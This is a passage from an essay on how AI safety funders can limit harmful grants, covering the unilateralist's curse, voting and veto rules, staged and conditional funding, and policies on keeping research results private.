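Written reasons help grantmakers learn from mistakes, even if they do not make reviewers agree. If a grantmaker writes "possible speed-up for training, accepted because the team will not release its code", a colleague can later check whether the team kept its code private and whether the speed-up happened. Writing the reason down takes a few minutes per grant and needs no points system. Reviewers would also notice when one of them ignores capabilities externalities and another treats them as disqualifying.

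### When one approval is enough

Careful grantmakers can still produce a bad result between them. Suppose five funders each wrongly approve a certain kind of harmful project 10% of the time, and decide independently. The chance that all five reject it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the project gets money 41% of the time. In general,

chance that somebody approves = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is each funder's chance of wrongly approving the project and N is the number of funders. With ten funders it rises to 65%.

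This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it with auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value. In their model, unselfish and unbiased people each estimate an action's value with some random error and go ahead if their estimate is positive, so the most optimistic estimate decides whether the action happens. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

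The number of AI safety funders is growing, and the outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund say in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they regularly advise new ones. More funders make it less likely that a good project goes unfunded, but also give a bad project more chances to get funded.

A funder that cannot consult the others can protect itself by approving a project only if its estimated value is above zero by some margin. Its approval changes the outcome only if every other funder has said no, so it should consider what the project is probably worth in that case. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The only person deciding should go ahead if the estimate is above 0. The threshold for each person rises to 0.54 when there are two people and to 1 when there are four.

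Grantmakers face the problem when an applicant whom another funder has rejected comes to them. 80,000 Hours calls this adverse selection and advises grantmakers to find out whether others passed on the project for good reasons. One EA Funds grantmaker thought that a good number of the projects existing funders turned down were harmful by those funders' own standards, or at best had little upside.

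Funders do not judge independently, since they talk to one another and consult the same experts. If all five always reach the same verdict, the chance that the harmful project gets money is 10%, compared with 41% if they decide independently. If they share a verdict half the time and decide independently the other half, it is about 25%. However, when a shared judgement is wrong, the project may get five grants instead of one, and no sceptical funder is left to point out the mistake.

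The table adds a good project, which each funder wrongly rejects 10% of the time.

| How the five funders decide | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough, independent judgements | 41% | Almost 100% |
| One approval is enough, judgements shared half the time | 25% | 95% |
| One approval is enough, judgements always shared | 10% | 90% |
| At least three must approve, independent judgements | 0.9% | 99% |
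| One objection blocks the grant, independent judgements | 0.001% | 59% |

If one objection is enough to block a grant, harmful projects almost never get through, but the good project goes unfunded 41% of the time. The most pessimistic funder now decides, which is the same mistake in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

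No AI safety funder can formally veto another's grants. But Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the field's money in 2026, so a project that needs $50 million may be unable to find another funder if Coefficient Giving rejects it. A project that needs $50,000 can apply to a dozen funds and needs only one to approve it. A single overoptimistic funder is therefore most dangerous for small grants, and a single overpessimistic one for large grants.

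### Voting, and what it would cost

In the table, requiring three approvals out of five does best overall. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, recommends a majority vote among those able to act, since one extreme opinion cannot decide the result. If a vote is impractical, each of them could instead act only if they think a majority would agree. Ajeya Cotra's survey before Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks was a similar check, although she asked people in the field rather than other funders.

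The Long-Term Future Fund did something like this internally. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one time. An average still gives one enthusiastic manager a lot of influence. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0, so the grant would go ahead even though two of the three managers scored it well below the threshold. For a project that might do serious harm, a fund could use the middle score instead, which is 2 in this example.

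A majority vote only helps if the voters judge independently. If all five funders share one judgement, the harmful project is again funded 10% of the time. Coefficient's usual arrangement of an investigator and one approver has a similar weakness. If both judged independently with the error rates in the table, a harmful project would pass 1% of the time. But the approver mostly sees the investigator's account of the project, so the real figure is probably higher.

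Voting also works against unusual ideas. Suppose a good project is so unconventional that each of five funders has only a 30% chance of approving it. The project gets funded 83% of the time if one approval is enough, but only 16% of the time if three are required. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history poses a problem for their argument, because much progress came from people, such as Galileo, who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. They suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures, or that past societies were so conformist that a little recklessness helped them.

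A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes this admission as a reason to reject the conclusion. The objection is reasonable for most research grants, where a failed project costs some money and a successful one can change the field. Small funds exist partly to back ideas that a majority would turn down. The case for conformity is stronger when a mistake is hard to reverse, as with a published training method or a new company with commercial investors. A funder could therefore act alone on ordinary grants and consult others when the worst outcome is serious and permanent.

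### Conditions on a grant

Funders can ask for changes to a risky project instead of approving it as it stands or refusing it. One example is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review for AI research. Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel of academics from several fields discusses it with them. Applicants must complete this process before they can receive funding.

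In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme at the university. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, reported in 2021 that 58% of the researchers they surveyed felt the review had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, so the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. All respondents were willing to go through the process again. The problems the panel raised most often included dual use, harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data.

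These are good results for a new procedure, but they measure researchers' opinions. A project can change without becoming safer, and researchers may like a review partly because it requires little of them. The procedure could still suit AI safety funders, who often ask applicants nothing about capabilities. If an applicant answers a written question with a vague promise, a panel can ask what the promise means. The panel would need different members, though, because someone good at spotting biased data may not see that a new evaluation would make an excellent training set.

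Funders can also pay in stages. 80,000 Hours mentions grants that guarantee more money if the team reaches certain milestones. For dual-use research, a funder might pay $200,000 for a year's work on a method to make models more honest, and promise another $400,000 if honesty improves while scores on general reasoning tests stay roughly level. This lets the funder wait for measurements that applicants cannot make before they have developed the method.

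If funding is staged, good researchers may not leave a secure job for one year's money. Stopping the second payment also does not undo earlier harm, for example if the team discovers and publishes a risky technique in the first six months.

Narrowing a grant's scope can prevent some harm, as Coefficient Giving tried to do when it excluded abilities with "agentic or deceptive potential" from its forecasting call. Funding only part of a plan, or a different project by the same team, is less reliable because the team can shift its other money between projects. For example, a laboratory might have $500,000 of its own and want to run a monitoring project and an agent-training project, each costing $500,000. If a safety funder pays for the monitoring, the laboratory can spend its own money on the agents, so the grant makes both projects possible even though it is designated for monitoring. If the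 laboratory would otherwise have spent its own money on monitoring, the grant's real effect is to add the agent training.

The funder can reduce this risk by asking what the team would do without the grant, and by paying for researchers' time as well as equipment. Paying for time helps because a researcher who works full-time on monitoring for two years is not training agents, whatever else the laboratory does with its money.

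### Keeping results private

A project's side effects on capabilities often depend on whether its results are published, so some organisations limit what they release. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made its new research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published a policy that sorts projects into secret ones, which only named people may know about; private ones, which a chosen group may discuss; and public ones.

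The institute's policy requires less of researchers than Conjecture's. Its default is simple and hard to break by accident, but it holds back harmless results that nobody gets round to releasing. Conjecture's levels let people share a result with the few outsiders who most need it, but somebody has to classify each project correctly, often before anyone knows how it will turn out.

In either case, secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the work and other safety researchers from building on it. A funder can restore some of the checking by having an expert read the work in confidence, but one reader will miss things that a whole field would notice. In late 2020 the institute announced that its private research had made much less progress than it had hoped. Because most of the work was unpublished, other researchers could learn little about which ideas had failed or why. If five teams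 each spend six months finding out that the same idea does not work, they spend two and a half years between them, and one short report could have saved most of that time.

One team's silence also does little good if other teams have the same result, since any one of them can make it public. This makes publishing a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He kept quiet at first and assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

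Biologists have dealt with the problem by agreeing on a procedure. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to seek outside advice on publishing them. The agreement had no legal force, but it made rival journals less likely to print a paper that a worried editor had turned down.

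AI safety funders could write a similar procedure into their grants. A team that found a large, unexpected gain in capabilities would have to tell a named outside reader before publishing, and wait perhaps 60 days for an answer. The team could publish everything else freely, so the field would lose little. The funder would need to agree the terms before the work began, because a team that has just made a major discovery has a strong incentive to think it harmless. If only one funder required this, the teams most eager to publish would take money from other funders instead.
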